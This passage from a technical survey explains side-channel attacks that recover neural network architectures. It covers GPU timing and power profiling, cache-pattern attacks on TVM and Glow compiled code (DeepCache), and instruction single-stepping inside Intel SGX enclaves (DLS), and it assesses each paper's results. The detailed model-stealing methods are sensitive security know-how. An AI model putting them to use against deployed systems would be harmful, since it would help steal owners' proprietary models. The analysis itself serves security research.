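In these GPU measurements, tanh's timing is closer to ReLU's than to sigmoid's, whereas earlier work on microcontrollers found tanh and sigmoid hard to tell apart by timing. As on microcontrollers, the times also depend on the software's routines.

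### Choosing from a known list

The attacks described so far try to rebuild a network the attacker has never seen. Two other GPU attacks only identify which of several known networks is running.

Horváth and colleagues recorded electromagnetic traces of 15 published image networks on a Jetson Nano. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim uses one of the 15 and has an identical device to practise on. Networks from the same family, such as the three DenseNets, produced similar patterns but ran for different lengths of time. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often dropped almost to zero. The group trained a classifier to recognize such differences and concluded that the networks are easy to distinguish using a single trace.

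EZClone identifies a model's architecture from a longer list, the 36 image architectures in torchvision, PyTorch's collection of standard image networks. It uses nvprof's summary of a whole run, which gives the number of calls to each kernel and the total and average time they took, so the attacker doesn't need to know the order of the kernels. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues collected 50 such summaries for each architecture and trained several classifiers on them.

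Three numbers were enough for 100% accuracy:

1. the total time spent in a kernel that compares values
2. the average time per call of the normalization kernel
3. the total time spent in one of the convolution kernels

A random forest classifier also made no mistakes when the victim models had different weights and 10 output classes instead of 1,000. Setting half of the weights to zero did not affect its accuracy, because PyTorch still performs the multiplications by zero. With 25 features instead of three, most classifiers needed only one profile of each architecture, which reduced preparation to less than half an hour.

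Like any attack that chooses from a set of known networks, EZClone would label a new design as one of the networks in its set. DeepSniffer makes more mistakes but can produce a layer sequence that is not in any such set.

The attacker also needs considerable access, because nvprof normally requires administrator rights. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues consider an attacker who is a customer running a licensed program on their own computer, unable to read its code. Such a customer might also be able to copy the network from memory while it runs, which would make the profile unnecessary.

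The same paper also presents an active attack, in which the attacker replaces the victim's copy of PyTorch with a modified one that behaves normally but has PyTorch's own profiler switched on. The profiler records the layers and their hyperparameters, and a small program turns the record back into PyTorch code. This worked for all the torchvision networks. The result shows how much a tampered library can reveal, but not what an unmodified framework leaks.

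### Transformers

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, but language models such as those behind ChatGPT are *transformers*. A transformer is a stack of similar layers built around attention, a calculation that combines information from different words in a text. Each layer performs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Some transformers have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output one word at a time.

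Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (*Energon*, 2025) tried to work out how many layers and attention heads a model has from a GPU's power and temperature. Cloud providers can divide one GPU among several customers and keep their computation and memory separate, but the power and temperature sensors still measure the whole chip. Any customer can read them with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, without special privileges.

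The tool took only about seven power readings per second, but they showed a clear pattern for a small transformer. Power rose slightly while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps as the decoder produced each word. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the steps to the decoder's growing input, since it reprocesses all the earlier words each time. Power stayed almost constant when a convolutional network ran on the same GPU.

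This staircase depends partly on the software. Many language model programs store intermediate results for earlier words instead of recalculating them. They would do far less extra work for each new word, so the steps would probably be much smaller.

In the main experiments, the attacker recorded 120 seconds of repeated use, or about 840 readings, on an NVIDIA A40. A classifier identified the families of eight public language models with 95% accuracy and those of eight vision models with 91.25% accuracy. The paper also reports 100% accuracy for hyperparameters.

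These figures are also for known networks. The group recorded 100 traces of each model, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest, so models such as a custom one with 12 layers and 16 heads appeared in both sets. The classifier could recognize that model by its overall power use without measuring the number of heads. Recovering a combination absent from the training data, such as 20 layers and 10 heads, would be a harder test.

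Two papers from 2026 study physical leaks from language models, but they target information other than architecture. *Kraken* shows that signals from an NVIDIA RTX 4090 reveal information such as the number of words or word fragments a model has generated, even at a distance. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* tries to recover the generated text and the user's prompt. Neither paper shows that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown transformer's architecture.

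### Changing the software between training and attack

A researcher could test whether a GPU attack works across frameworks by training it on one framework and using it on another. The table shows what changed between training and attack in four of the studies that trained classifiers.

| Study | Software | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | PyTorch with cuDNN | The networks |
| Maia and colleagues | PyTorch and TensorFlow, with fixed versions | The networks and, in some tests, the GPU |
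| Horváth and colleagues | TensorFlow models run by TensorRT | The weights |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues | PyTorch | The weights and, in one test, the GPU and the version of CUDA |

Maia and colleagues come closest to comparing frameworks. They examined signals from PyTorch and TensorFlow to check that the signal depends on the type of operation and not on the numbers in it. But they don't report accuracy separately for each framework, and they assume that the attacker trains on the same framework as the victim. They kept software versions fixed because they expected updates to alter the signal. An optimized runtime that merges steps would create new types of step, so they suggest adding examples of these to the training data.

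EZClone's test on a second GPU shows that a trained classifier can lose much of its accuracy on a different machine. EZClone trained its classifiers on a Quadro RTX 8000 with version 10.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and attacked a Tesla T4 with version 11.2. The random forest's accuracy fell from 100% to 41.7%, while the best classifier reached 72.2%. All 25 kernels that it relied on were present on both machines, so the difference lay in their timings. Because the GPU and the CUDA version changed together, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the software.

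Horváth and colleagues noticed a similar problem with running times. MobileNetV2 took longer than the original MobileNet on their Jetson Nano, but its designers had found it faster on a phone with TensorFlow Lite, and Malan and colleagues' TensorFlow Lite timings agree with the designers. An attacker who used the phone timings on the Jetson would mix up the two networks. Here too, both the hardware and the software changed.

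The evidence on GPUs comes mainly from convolutional networks, and each attack is tied to one framework, most often PyTorch. To test more cleanly whether an attack transfers between frameworks, researchers could run the same networks in PyTorch and TensorFlow on one GPU, with the same version of cuDNN, and apply a classifier trained on one framework to traces from the other. Convolutions might produce similar traces, since both frameworks can call cuDNN for them. Activations and additions would be more likely to differ, because frameworks often supply their own kernels for them.

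## Compiled models without a shared library (2024)

A program produced by a deep learning compiler runs without a framework or a separate library, so an attacker has no shared functions to watch and no familiar GEMM routine whose blocks they could count. Liu and colleagues still recovered architectures from such programs with DeepCache, using only Prime+Probe. Their attack exploits the regular cache access patterns of compiled code, which the compiler creates on purpose to make the network run faster.

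### What TVM and Glow do

The DeepCache experiments cover two compilers. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Amazon later used for its machine learning services. *Glow* (Rotem, Fix and colleagues, 2018) describes the other, from Facebook.

A framework's general functions have to handle layers of any size, but a compiler can generate code for the exact sizes in one network. Glow accepts only fixed sizes, including the batch size, so an owner who wants to process batches of one and eight inputs has to compile the network twice.

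The compiler first simplifies the network as a whole. The most important change for side channels is *operator fusion*, which merges neighbouring operators into one. Take the convolution with 128 input channels and 256 output channels of 14 × 14, followed by a ReLU. Without fusion, the program stores 256 × 14 × 14 = 50,176 results, reads them all back and replaces the negative ones with zero. A fused program makes the replacement before it stores each result. Chen and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.2 to 2 times from fusion on an NVIDIA GPU. Their rules for what can merge depend on the kind of operator:

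| Kind of operator | Example | Fusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Addition | Several can merge into one |
| Reduction | Sum | Can absorb one-to-one operators before it |
| Complex, with a fusable output | Convolution | Can absorb element-by-element operators after it |
| Opaque | Sorting | Cannot merge with anything |

The compiler then generates code for each operator that remains. TVM produces many equivalent versions of the same loops and uses a machine learning model to predict which will run fastest on the target processor. Glow breaks larger operators into simpler ones. For example, a fully connected layer becomes a matrix multiplication and an addition. On CPUs, Glow runs these simpler operators with routines from its own library, libjit.

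Fusion alone hides information that earlier attacks need. DeepRecon counts calls to a ReLU function, which a compiled network may not have. DeepSniffer works out layer sizes from the data that each ReLU reads from memory, and a fused ReLU reads none. ResNet18, one of the two networks that Liu and colleagues attacked, has 20 convolutions, 20 normalization steps, 17 ReLUs, 8 additions, 2 pooling layers and 1 fully connected layer. They list only 23 operators in it, which equals the combined number of convolutions, pooling layers and fully connected layers. The other 45 steps were either fused into these operators or not counted.

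### Why the earlier cache attacks fail

Liu and colleagues give three reasons why the earlier cache attacks do not work on compiled networks.

The first is the lack of shared memory, which Flush+Reload requires. A compiled network contains its own code and weights, and other programs on the machine are unlikely to contain identical memory pages that the host could merge. TVM may be an exception. In the design Chen and colleagues describe, a small runtime loads and runs the generated code. If the owner installs this runtime as a separate library, other TVM users could share it, and an attacker might be able to see when each operator starts. Liu and colleagues studied self-contained programs.

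The second reason is that the attacker has no code to study in advance. Cache Telepathy requires a library for this, but here there is none, and the DeepCache attacker does not have a copy of the victim's program. (An attacker with a copy could use one of the decompilers that researchers have built to recover a network from its executable.) This reason seems weaker for Glow than for TVM, because libjit's source code is public. Glow may adapt libjit's routines to each network, but an attacker could still learn their general structure.

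The third reason is that the compiler optimizes each network separately, so the same convolution may leave different cache traces in two networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that this rules out GANRED, which rebuilds a network by matching traces layer by layer. They infer this from how compilers work and did not test GANRED. But their own attack, DeepCache, looks up the victim's operators in recordings from other networks, which would fail if the same convolution usually left very different traces. Its success suggests that the variation is often small, so GANRED might work on some compiled networks.

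### How hyperparameters shape the loops

A simple direct version of the example convolution, with six nested loops, uses the cache poorly because other data has often replaced an input value by the time the program needs it again. Compilers therefore divide the work into blocks, as linear algebra libraries do with matrices. In the blocked version that Liu and colleagues print, each block contains 32 output channels and 8 input channels, and the code handles half an output row at a time.

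| Loop, from outermost to innermost | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| Blocks of output channels, combined with output rows | (256/32) × 14 = 112 |
| Halves of an output row | 2 |
| Blocks of input channels | 128/8 = 16 |
| Filter rows | 3 |
| Filter columns | 3 |
| Input channels in a block | 8 |
| Output positions in half a row | 7 |
| Output channels in a block | 32 |

The repetitions multiply to 57,802,752, the same number of multiplications as in the simple version. Only the order has changed.

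Combining one block of input channels with one block of output channels takes 8 × 32 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 weights. With a stride of 2, seven neighbouring output positions depend on three rows of 15 input values in each of the eight channels, or 360 values. The block contributes to 7 × 32 = 224 outputs. At four bytes per number, these values take about 11 KB, which fits in a 32 KB level-1 cache. The program uses only this memory for 16,128 multiplications, then moves on to the next block of input channels. After 16 blocks, it has finished the 224 outputs. It runs this sequence 112 × 2 = 224 times to complete the layer.

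An attacker who watches the cache can therefore see a repeating pattern. Liu and colleagues call the pattern LoopI and the number of times it occurs LoopO. Both depend on the hyperparameters. If the block sizes stayed the same, a layer with 512 output channels would need 448 repeats instead of 224. With 64 input channels instead of 128, there would still be 224 repeats, but each would contain half as many multiplications. With a 1 × 1 filter and the same output size, each would contain a ninth as many.

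The compiler may also change the block sizes. In the experiments, one 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels has blocks of 512 and 32, and a 1 × 1 convolution with 128 input and 256 output channels has blocks of 64 and 16.

The attacker does not need to work out which loop causes which part of the trace, as long as different operators leave different patterns. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with simulated, noise-free traces of three convolutions, two from TVM and one from Glow. Each trace had a clear and different repeating pattern. They describe the loops as a unique identifier for each operator, but three examples cannot establish that, and some Glow operators later turned out to leave almost identical traces in the level-1 cache.

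The compiler also rearranges the weights in memory so that the processor can multiply several numbers at once. For a fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs, for example, it stores the weights in 125 groups of eight outputs. An attacker who copied the weights from memory by some other method would need to know this *memory layout* to put them back in order. DeepCache therefore tries to identify the layout along with the hyperparameters.

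### How DeepCache reads a trace

The attacker is an ordinary user who shares a processor core or the last-level cache with the victim. They can run the network on any input, including random noise, because the loops do not depend on the values they process. They also know which compiler the owner used. Each round of Prime+Probe produces a row of zeros and ones, with one value per monitored cache set. The stacked rows look like a black-and-white image.

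Before the attack, the attacker compiles many known operators, records their traces and trains two neural networks on them.

The first network reduces a piece of a trace to a short list of numbers, such as 128, that represents the repeating pattern. It learns to do this by *contrastive learning*, which means comparing examples. Two recordings of the same operator should give similar lists despite the noise, while recordings of different operators should give different ones. To measure similarity, Liu and colleagues multiply two lists position by position and add the products, an operation known as the dot product. Writing F for the network and x₁ to xₙ for recordings of n operators, the probability that a new trace x comes from operator i is

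exp(F(xᵢ)·F(x)) / (exp(F(x₁)·F(x)) + … + exp(F(xₙ)·F(x)))

If three operators have dot products of 3, 1 and 1, the first gets a probability of 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 79%. Training raises the probability of the correct operator and lowers those of the others. The pieces start at random points in the trace, so the network learns to recognize a pattern wherever it begins.

The attacker counts the repeats using the second network, an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Most rows of a trace resemble the rows just before them, because the program moves steadily through memory, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct these well. The jump from one repeat to the next is rare, so it reconstructs those rows badly. The attacker finds the badly reconstructed rows and counts the repeats between them. This method does not depend on features specific to convolutions,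 so Liu and colleagues expect it to work on new kinds of operator.

DeepCache uses this step to count repeats within a single operator, although Mohammadi and colleagues summarize it as finding the boundaries between layers. An attacker who records a whole run must also find where each operator begins and ends.

The autoencoder is meant to use information about which cache sets are active together, but the published formula does not measure this. For two sets with values v and w in each row, the formula averages (v + w)/2 over all rows. If each set has the value 1 in half of the rows and 0 in the rest, the result is 0.5 whether the sets are active in the same rows or have no active rows in common. Averaging v × w would give 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the formula may be a misprint.

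Finally, the attacker compares the pattern and the number of repeats with a database of known operators and takes the closest match. Each entry lists the operator's type, hyperparameters and memory layout. The DeepCache attacker can record a new operator and add it to the database, whereas a classifier such as DeepTheft's chooses from a fixed set of answers. But DeepCache cannot return a layer shape that is missing from the database.

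### TVM compared with Glow

Liu and colleagues collected 30 image classification networks with 372 operators from the ONNX Zoo, a public collection. The total probably counts each distinct operator once, because it averages about 12 per network and ResNet18 alone has 23. They kept ResNet18 and VGG16 out of the training data and used them as victims. They compiled the networks with both TVM and Glow and ran the attack on an Intel Core i7-9700K, a desktop processor. The table shows the share they recovered correctly.

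| Cache and target | TVM, ResNet18 | TVM, VGG16 | Glow, ResNet18 | Glow, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1: operator types | 95.2% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| Level-1: hyperparameters | 96.2% | 89.5% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| Level-1: memory layouts | 100% | 100% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Last-level: operator types | 95.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-level: hyperparameters | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
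| Last-level: memory layouts | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results come from very few operators, so one mistake changes operator-type accuracy by about five percentage points. It is also unclear how many operators were counted. An accuracy of 95.2% matches 20 correct operators out of 21, but ResNet18 has 23, and no whole number of correct operators out of 23 gives 95.2%.

In some results, DeepCache did better on hyperparameters than on operator types, although hyperparameters have many more possible values. Liu and colleagues explain that DeepCache missed some operators without weights, such as pooling layers, but correctly identified the layouts of the others.

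DeepCache can recover all of a network's hyperparameters only if its database already contains every layer shape in that network. The training data excluded ResNet18 and VGG16, but ResNet18 uses convolutions of the same shapes as the larger ResNet34, and VGG16 shares its layer shapes with the larger VGG19. The ONNX Zoo includes both larger networks. The experiment therefore shows that DeepCache can recognize known operators in a different arrangement.

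The results for the last-level cache matter more in practice, because the attacker does not have to share a core with the victim. But they come from a desktop processor, and the attack could be much less accurate on recent Intel server processors, whose last-level cache works differently.

### Why the larger cache revealed more about Glow

For Glow's ResNet18, an attack on the level-1 cache recovered only 71.9% of the hyperparameters, compared with 100% from the last-level cache, even though level-1 attacks usually give cleaner measurements. Liu and colleagues looked at the machine code and found that Glow had failed to divide some convolutions into blocks that fit the level-1 cache.

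In the paper's example, an inner loop runs 512 times and reads 128 bytes each time, or two cache lines of 64 bytes. It reads 64 KB in total, but the level-1 cache holds only 32 KB, so the loop fills the cache after 256 passes and then fills it again. By the end of one round of Prime+Probe, the loop has used every cache set, and the attacker learns almost nothing about its access pattern.

The attacker can still see the boundaries between repeats in such a trace, but several Glow operators leave nearly identical patterns between those boundaries, so DeepCache confuses these operators. Liu and colleagues attribute nine of the twelve errors in the level-1 results to this problem, although elsewhere they give the total as eleven.

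The last-level cache on the test machine holds 12 MB, so 64 KB is about half a percent of it. The same loop uses only some cache sets, which produces a recognizable pattern. The attacker monitored only a small part of the cache, because checking all of it would have taken too long, and this was enough to identify every operator that Glow compiled.

The last-level cache did not always help. For TVM's ResNet18, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.6% for hyperparameters and from 100% to 91.9% for memory layouts. TVM had divided most of the model's convolutions into blocks that fit in the level-1 cache, so the level-1 traces already contained clear patterns.

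Better optimization can make a network easier to attack. The TVM-style code in the worked example repeatedly uses about 11 KB of memory and leaves most of the level-1 cache untouched, while Glow's slower code overwrites its own traces in the cache. Liu and colleagues expect that improvements to Glow would make its programs more vulnerable to level-1 cache attacks. The network and processor were the same for both compilers, so the gap between 96.2% and 71.9% on ResNet18 comes from the software stack.

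### From operators to a complete network

DeepCache recovers a list of operators but not how they connect. Liu and colleagues estimate that a network with N operators has N × 2^(N−1) possible connection patterns if the attacker knows only the number and types of operators. That gives about 22 million patterns for VGG16's 21 operators and 96 million for ResNet18's 23.

The attacker can rule out most of these by comparing sizes, as in Hong and colleagues' reconstruction of machine-designed networks. One part of ResNet18 has three convolutions. The first takes 64 channels of 56 × 56 and produces 128 channels of 28 × 28, and the second keeps that size. The third is on a shortcut and has the same input and output sizes as the first. It needs a 56 × 56 input, so it cannot use the output of either of the others. In this part, comparing sizes reduces 128 possible patterns to one.

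For the complete networks, DeepCache left 16 possible connection patterns for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. Cache Telepathy also left 16 candidates for VGG16, but its candidates differ in their layers, whereas DeepCache's differ only in how the layers connect. An attacker who guessed that VGG16 is a simple chain would not need to search DeepCache's candidates.

The same size rules help correct errors. Wrong matches often have a low similarity score, so the attacker can look at the next-best entries in the database and choose one that fits the neighbouring operators. Liu and colleagues checked by hand and found that this could fix eight of the eleven errors they counted in the level-1 results.

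*The Devil is in the (Micro-) Architectures*, a talk by Chen, Liu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference, described how an attacker could use an extracted architecture. The attacker compiles a network with the same architecture but different weights, then searches its code for bits that ruin its accuracy when a hardware fault flips them. About 45% of the bits found this way also worked on the victim's program. The two programs must therefore have had similar code despite their different weights, which supports the idea that the loops in the code depend on the architecture.

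### Fused layers on a GPU

Fusion also disrupts attacks on GPUs, because one kernel may compute several layers. In *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that earlier attacks fail on networks that TVM has fused. They trained a new attack on GPU traces from such networks.

The attack has two phases. In the first, a recurrent network with attention learns how TVM fuses operations within and between layers, and estimates which operations a trace contains. If a kernel combined a convolution, a normalization step and a ReLU, for example, the attacker would have to recover all three from one event. In the second phase, another model uses the usual timing and order of operations to turn these estimates into a sequence of layers.

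According to the abstract, this method outperforms earlier attacks and is the first to work on both convolutional networks and recurrent ones, which process sequences such as text step by step. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show how much of the lost information the attack recovers. It describes recovering only the sequence of layers, not their sizes, which DeepCache recovers on CPUs.

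The security company Mindgard proposes tuning with TVM as a defence, because it changes the kernels that a DeepSniffer-style attacker observes. This may stop an attacker who has trained only on ordinary PyTorch traces, but one who trains on tuned networks, as Sun and colleagues did, could be harder to stop.

### What the attacker has to rebuild for each compiler

The leak that DeepCache exploits should appear in most fast software for CPUs. To run fast, a program has to reuse data while it is still in the cache, so it divides layers into blocks, and the size of a layer affects the number or size of its blocks. Liu and colleagues used the same two-stage method to find usable patterns in the output of both TVM and Glow. They also expect the attack to work on recurrent networks, which these compilers break down into fully connected layers, but their accuracy figures cover only image networks.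 PyTorch has offered compilation since version 2.0, so this kind of attack may become relevant to ordinary PyTorch users.

The operator database is specific to one compiler. Liu and colleagues write that a network's architecture uniquely determines its optimized loops, regardless of the weights. This can be true only if the compiler's version, its settings and the target processor stay the same. TVM chooses between many versions of each loop, so two owners who tune the same network differently could get different loops.

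Suppose another owner's copy of TVM divides the 256 output channels of the example convolution into blocks of 16 instead of 32. The outer loops would repeat 16 × 14 × 2 = 448 times, with 129,024 multiplications in each repeat. A convolution with 64 input channels and 512 output channels, in blocks of 8 and 32 respectively, would give the same two numbers. The positions of the active cache sets might still distinguish the two convolutions, but an attacker whose database contained only blocks of 32 could easily choose the wrong one.

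The published tests do not try a TVM database against a Glow program, or a database from one TVM tuning against a program from another. An attacker who knows the compiler can build a suitable database automatically by compiling and recording operators on a similar machine. The compiler may be easy to identify, since cloud providers often advertise it, as Amazon does with TVM. Its version and tuning settings would be harder to learn.

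## One attack on three runtimes inside an Intel SGX enclave (2025–2026)

A company that does not trust the owner of a rented server can run its neural network in an enclave, such as one created with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Park and colleagues still recovered most of the architecture of networks in SGX enclaves by timing nearly every instruction. They tested their attack, DNN Latency Sequencing (DLS), on Darknet, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime, and reported separate results for each. These results show more clearly than most earlier work how much an attack's success depends on the software.

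### What an enclave protects

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. The company can load the trained network into the enclave remotely, and the enclave can store it on disk in encrypted form. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel has discontinued SGX on processors for personal computers. SGX is still widely available on Intel's Xeon server processors, and its advertised uses include protecting machine learning.

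SGX does not protect against side channels based on timing or memory access. Intel expects developers to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Such code is much harder to write when the secret is the architecture, because a layer with more filters usually needs more work regardless of the software that runs it.

An enclave stops some of the earlier attacks. Its code is in its own protected pages, so there is no shared copy for Flush+Reload to time, and DeepRecon cannot work. Park and colleagues add that recent updates to Intel's processors blur the energy readings when SGX is enabled, which hinders attacks like DeepTheft. Prime+Probe remains possible because the enclave shares caches with other programs.

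### How the host times a single instruction

An enclave has no operating system of its own. The host controls when it runs and can pause it with a timer interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop the current program and run the operating system. Operating systems routinely use these interrupts to share a processor between programs.

SGX-Step, a research tool from 2017, interrupts the enclave so soon after it resumes that the processor completes only about one instruction. The host measures the time between resumption and interruption as the latency of that instruction. Repeating this until the network finishes running produces a trace with one latency for nearly every instruction.

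An attacker can learn very little from a single reading. It includes the time the processor takes to enter and leave the enclave, which is far longer than the instruction takes. In an example from Park and colleagues, all the readings are between about 8,100 and 10,000, although most instructions take only a few processor cycles. Many different instructions take about the same time, and the same instruction sometimes takes longer, for example when its data is not in the cache. The processor also sometimes completes no instruction, or more than one, before the interrupt.

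The host can also see which 4 KB page of memory each instruction is in, because the processor marks pages as used in a table that the host can read. It cannot see where in the page the instruction is.

Intel has since introduced AEX-Notify, a defence against precise single-stepping, but *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does not entirely prevent attacks that count interrupts.

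### From latencies to functions

DLS first reduces the noise by averaging many runs of the same network. One missing instruction would shift every later reading by one place, so the attack lines up the runs page by page. If two runs record three instructions on a page and another records only two, the attack leaves out the shorter run for that page and averages the other two. In the paper's example, readings of 8,464 and 8,856 for the same instruction become 8,660.

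Next, a neural network labels every reading with the function it belongs to, using the readings before and after it as context. To train this classifier, the attacker runs other networks in an enclave with Intel's debugging features switched on. These features reveal the address of each instruction, and therefore which function it belongs to.

Park and colleagues group functions that are too similar to tell apart, for example because they contain the same simple loop that fills an array. They also merge small functions with the larger function that calls them. Darknet handles all activation functions in a single routine with a branch for each type, so in that case they split the routine and give each branch its own label.

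The attack then replaces each run of identical labels with a single label, which turns millions of readings into a short list of functions. Darknet runs the network in a loop that calls each layer in turn, so each return to this loop marks the start of a new layer. Counting the returns gives the number of layers.

The functions between two returns reveal the type of layer:

| Layer in Darknet | What its functions do |
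|---|---|
| Convolution | Clear the output, copy patches into a matrix, multiply matrices, normalize or add biases, apply the activation |
| Fully connected | Clear the output, multiply matrices, normalize or add biases, apply the activation |
| Shortcut | Copy values, add them, apply the activation |
| Route (passes on the outputs of earlier layers) | Copy values |
| Softmax | Compute the softmax |
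| Max pooling or average pooling | Do everything in one function |

The attacker can also learn some hyperparameters at this stage. Darknet skips copying patches into a matrix if the filters are 1 × 1, so the missing step reveals the filter size. If noise has corrupted the list of functions, the attacker looks for the known list with the smallest edit distance to it.

Dropout and cost layers remain ambiguous because both matter only during training, and Darknet runs identical instructions for them when the network makes a prediction. The attack tells them apart by their neighbouring layers.

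### From functions to hyperparameters

To find most of the sizes, the attacker has to count how often each loop repeats. DLS does this by dividing a function into *basic blocks*, which are runs of instructions that the processor always enters at the beginning and leaves at the end. A loop repeats the same blocks, and a branch leads to one of several blocks.

For example, the Darknet function that adds biases in a fully connected layer loops over the outputs. If the attacker recovers the block sequence b1, b2, b3, b2, b3, b2, b3, b4, block b3 ran three times, so the layer has three outputs.

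The attacker cannot see the blocks directly, only the latencies they produce. For each function, the attacker therefore prepares a list of blocks with their lengths, their typical latencies and the blocks that can follow them. The attack compares part of the victim's trace with a block by calculating the distance between the two. For readings o and typical latencies k in a block of d instructions, the distance is

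√((o₁ − k₁)² + … + (o_d − k_d)²)

Suppose the adjusted readings are 10, 40 and 12. A block with typical values of 12, 38 and 10 has a distance of about 3.5 from them, and a block with 30, 15 and 20 has a distance of 33. The processor probably ran the block with the smaller distance.

DLS uses a hidden semi-Markov model, in which unseen states each last for several observations. The blocks are the states and the latencies are the observations. Among the sequences the program could have followed, the Viterbi algorithm finds the one that best fits the whole trace. Choosing the best match for each block separately would produce impossible sequences, because short blocks often resemble each other.

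The attack then calculates a convolution's stride and padding from these sizes. The published formula for each requires the other, so the attacker presumably tries small whole numbers. For the example convolution, the attacker can reject a padding of 1 because it would give a stride of 28/13, which is not a whole number.

### Results for the three runtimes

For Darknet, Park and colleagues generated 300 networks to train the attack and another 100 as victims. They started from 24 preset combinations of layers and chose the hyperparameters at random from lists of common values. They used the same numbers of networks for TensorFlow Lite, then converted those networks to run on ONNX Runtime. They ran all the experiments on one desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700.

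| | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 75.0–100% | 68.2–100% | 65.5–100% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 5.2 | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| Function groups | 33 | 68 | 216 |
| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Outputs of fully connected layers | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Window size, max pooling | 71% | 58% | 72% |
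| Window size, average pooling | Not reported | 88% | 83% |

Park and colleagues define a network's accuracy as the share of its components that the attack identified correctly. A component is a single fact about the network, such as one layer's type or number of filters. A network with 40 components and one mistake scores 97.5%, even though the attacker has the wrong architecture. The mean accuracy is therefore different from the share of networks that the attack recovered without error.

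Layer types are easier to recover than sizes, and they raise the attack's overall mean accuracy. The attack identified every layer type correctly in TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime, but its reported accuracies for individual hyperparameters average only about 84% (unweighted) in both, compared with 91% for Darknet. The overall mean is lower for ONNX Runtime than for TensorFlow Lite, probably because the attack did worse on the number, size and padding of filters, which are more common than the max pooling components on which it did better.

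On Darknet, the classifier labelled 87 of the 100 victim traces without error and made fewer than ten errors in each of another 12. The remaining trace had about 570 errors. Park and colleagues reduced that number by averaging the runs again using the exact address of each instruction. An enclave in normal use does not reveal these addresses, so a real attacker could not have made this correction.

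They also attacked LeNet and VGG-7, two published designs, running on Darknet. VGG-7 is a small relative of VGG-16 with four convolutions and three fully connected layers. The attack correctly identified the type of every layer in both designs. It got some hyperparameters wrong for one convolution and one pooling layer in LeNet, and chose the wrong activation function for one layer in VGG-7. Neither design follows any of the 24 preset combinations used to generate the attack's training networks, so the attack does more than recognize those combinations.

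### Why the runtimes leak different amounts

In Darknet, the attacker can measure some layer sizes in several functions. Loops in seven functions depend on the output size of a convolution, and loops in six depend on the number of outputs of a fully connected layer, so if noise spoils one count, the attacker can use another. But the window size and stride of a max-pooling layer affect only one function. Park and colleagues suggest that this is why the attack recovered only 71% of these values, compared with at least 96% for every hyperparameter of a convolution.

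In TensorFlow Lite, average pooling was easier than max pooling, at 88% compared with 58%, and redundancy does not explain the difference. The reason may be that a program computing an average adds every value in the window, so it can follow the same path each time. When finding a maximum, it may take a different branch whenever it meets a larger value, which makes the sequence of blocks depend on the image. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

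An attacker can work out convolution sizes in TensorFlow Lite by counting function calls. The convolution routine calls a function named Offset twice for every multiplication, once to locate the input value and once to locate the weight. In the example convolution, each output value takes 1,152 multiplications and therefore up to 2,304 calls. The innermost loop goes through the 128 input channels, with the same short gap between channels. The program runs more instructions between calls when it moves to the next column of the filter, and more still when it moves to the next row. An attacker who counts the calls between these longer gaps can infer that there are 128 channels, three columns and three rows. The attack recovered every filter size in TensorFlow Lite this way, without identifying any basic blocks in the convolution.

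The recovered list of TensorFlow Lite operations has no separate entry for ReLU, which the convolution routine applies by limiting its output values. The same code could run a convolution with or without ReLU, with only the limits changed. Park and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for these built-in activations, so identifying every operation correctly does not show that the attack found every ReLU.

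ONNX Runtime splits a fully connected layer into a multiplication and an addition, so the attacker has to recognize the two as one layer and distinguish this addition from one that belongs to a shortcut. It also runs transpositions, which rearrange data. The conversion from TensorFlow Lite probably added them, since the two formats usually store image channels in a different order. An attacker who copied the list of operators exactly would get a network that computes the right result but has extra operators.

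The split itself did little to hinder the attack, which recovered 98% of the output sizes of fully connected layers. The amount of code may have mattered more. ONNX Runtime used 493 functions to run these networks, compared with 105 for TensorFlow Lite, so the classifier had many more patterns to separate. Park and colleagues do not explain why ONNX Runtime's results varied so much from one network to another.

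### Whether the runtimes used optimized code

For TensorFlow Lite, Park and colleagues used another developer's published SGX port, not the version that runs on phones. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Tensorflow Lite For Intel SGX*, it is a minimal port of TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, the version for very small devices. It handles only networks with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and its developer made it for research and warns against using it to protect real models.

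This version computes a convolution with plain nested loops, which make the sizes easy to count, whereas ordinary TensorFlow Lite uses an optimized library, XNNPACK, for many of its operators. The attack also treats Offset as a separate function. Optimizing compilers usually copy such short functions into the code that calls them, so the compiler may have applied little optimization here. If it had removed the separate calls, the attacker would have had to find the loops in some other way.

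Darknet also used simple code. The function names in the attack show that Darknet ran its own matrix multiplication instead of calling a library such as OpenBLAS. The evidence for ONNX Runtime is less clear, because Park and colleagues used Microsoft's port for enclaves but do not say how they built it or which convolution routines it ran. Ecosyste.ms lists the port as archived, with its last update in December 2022.

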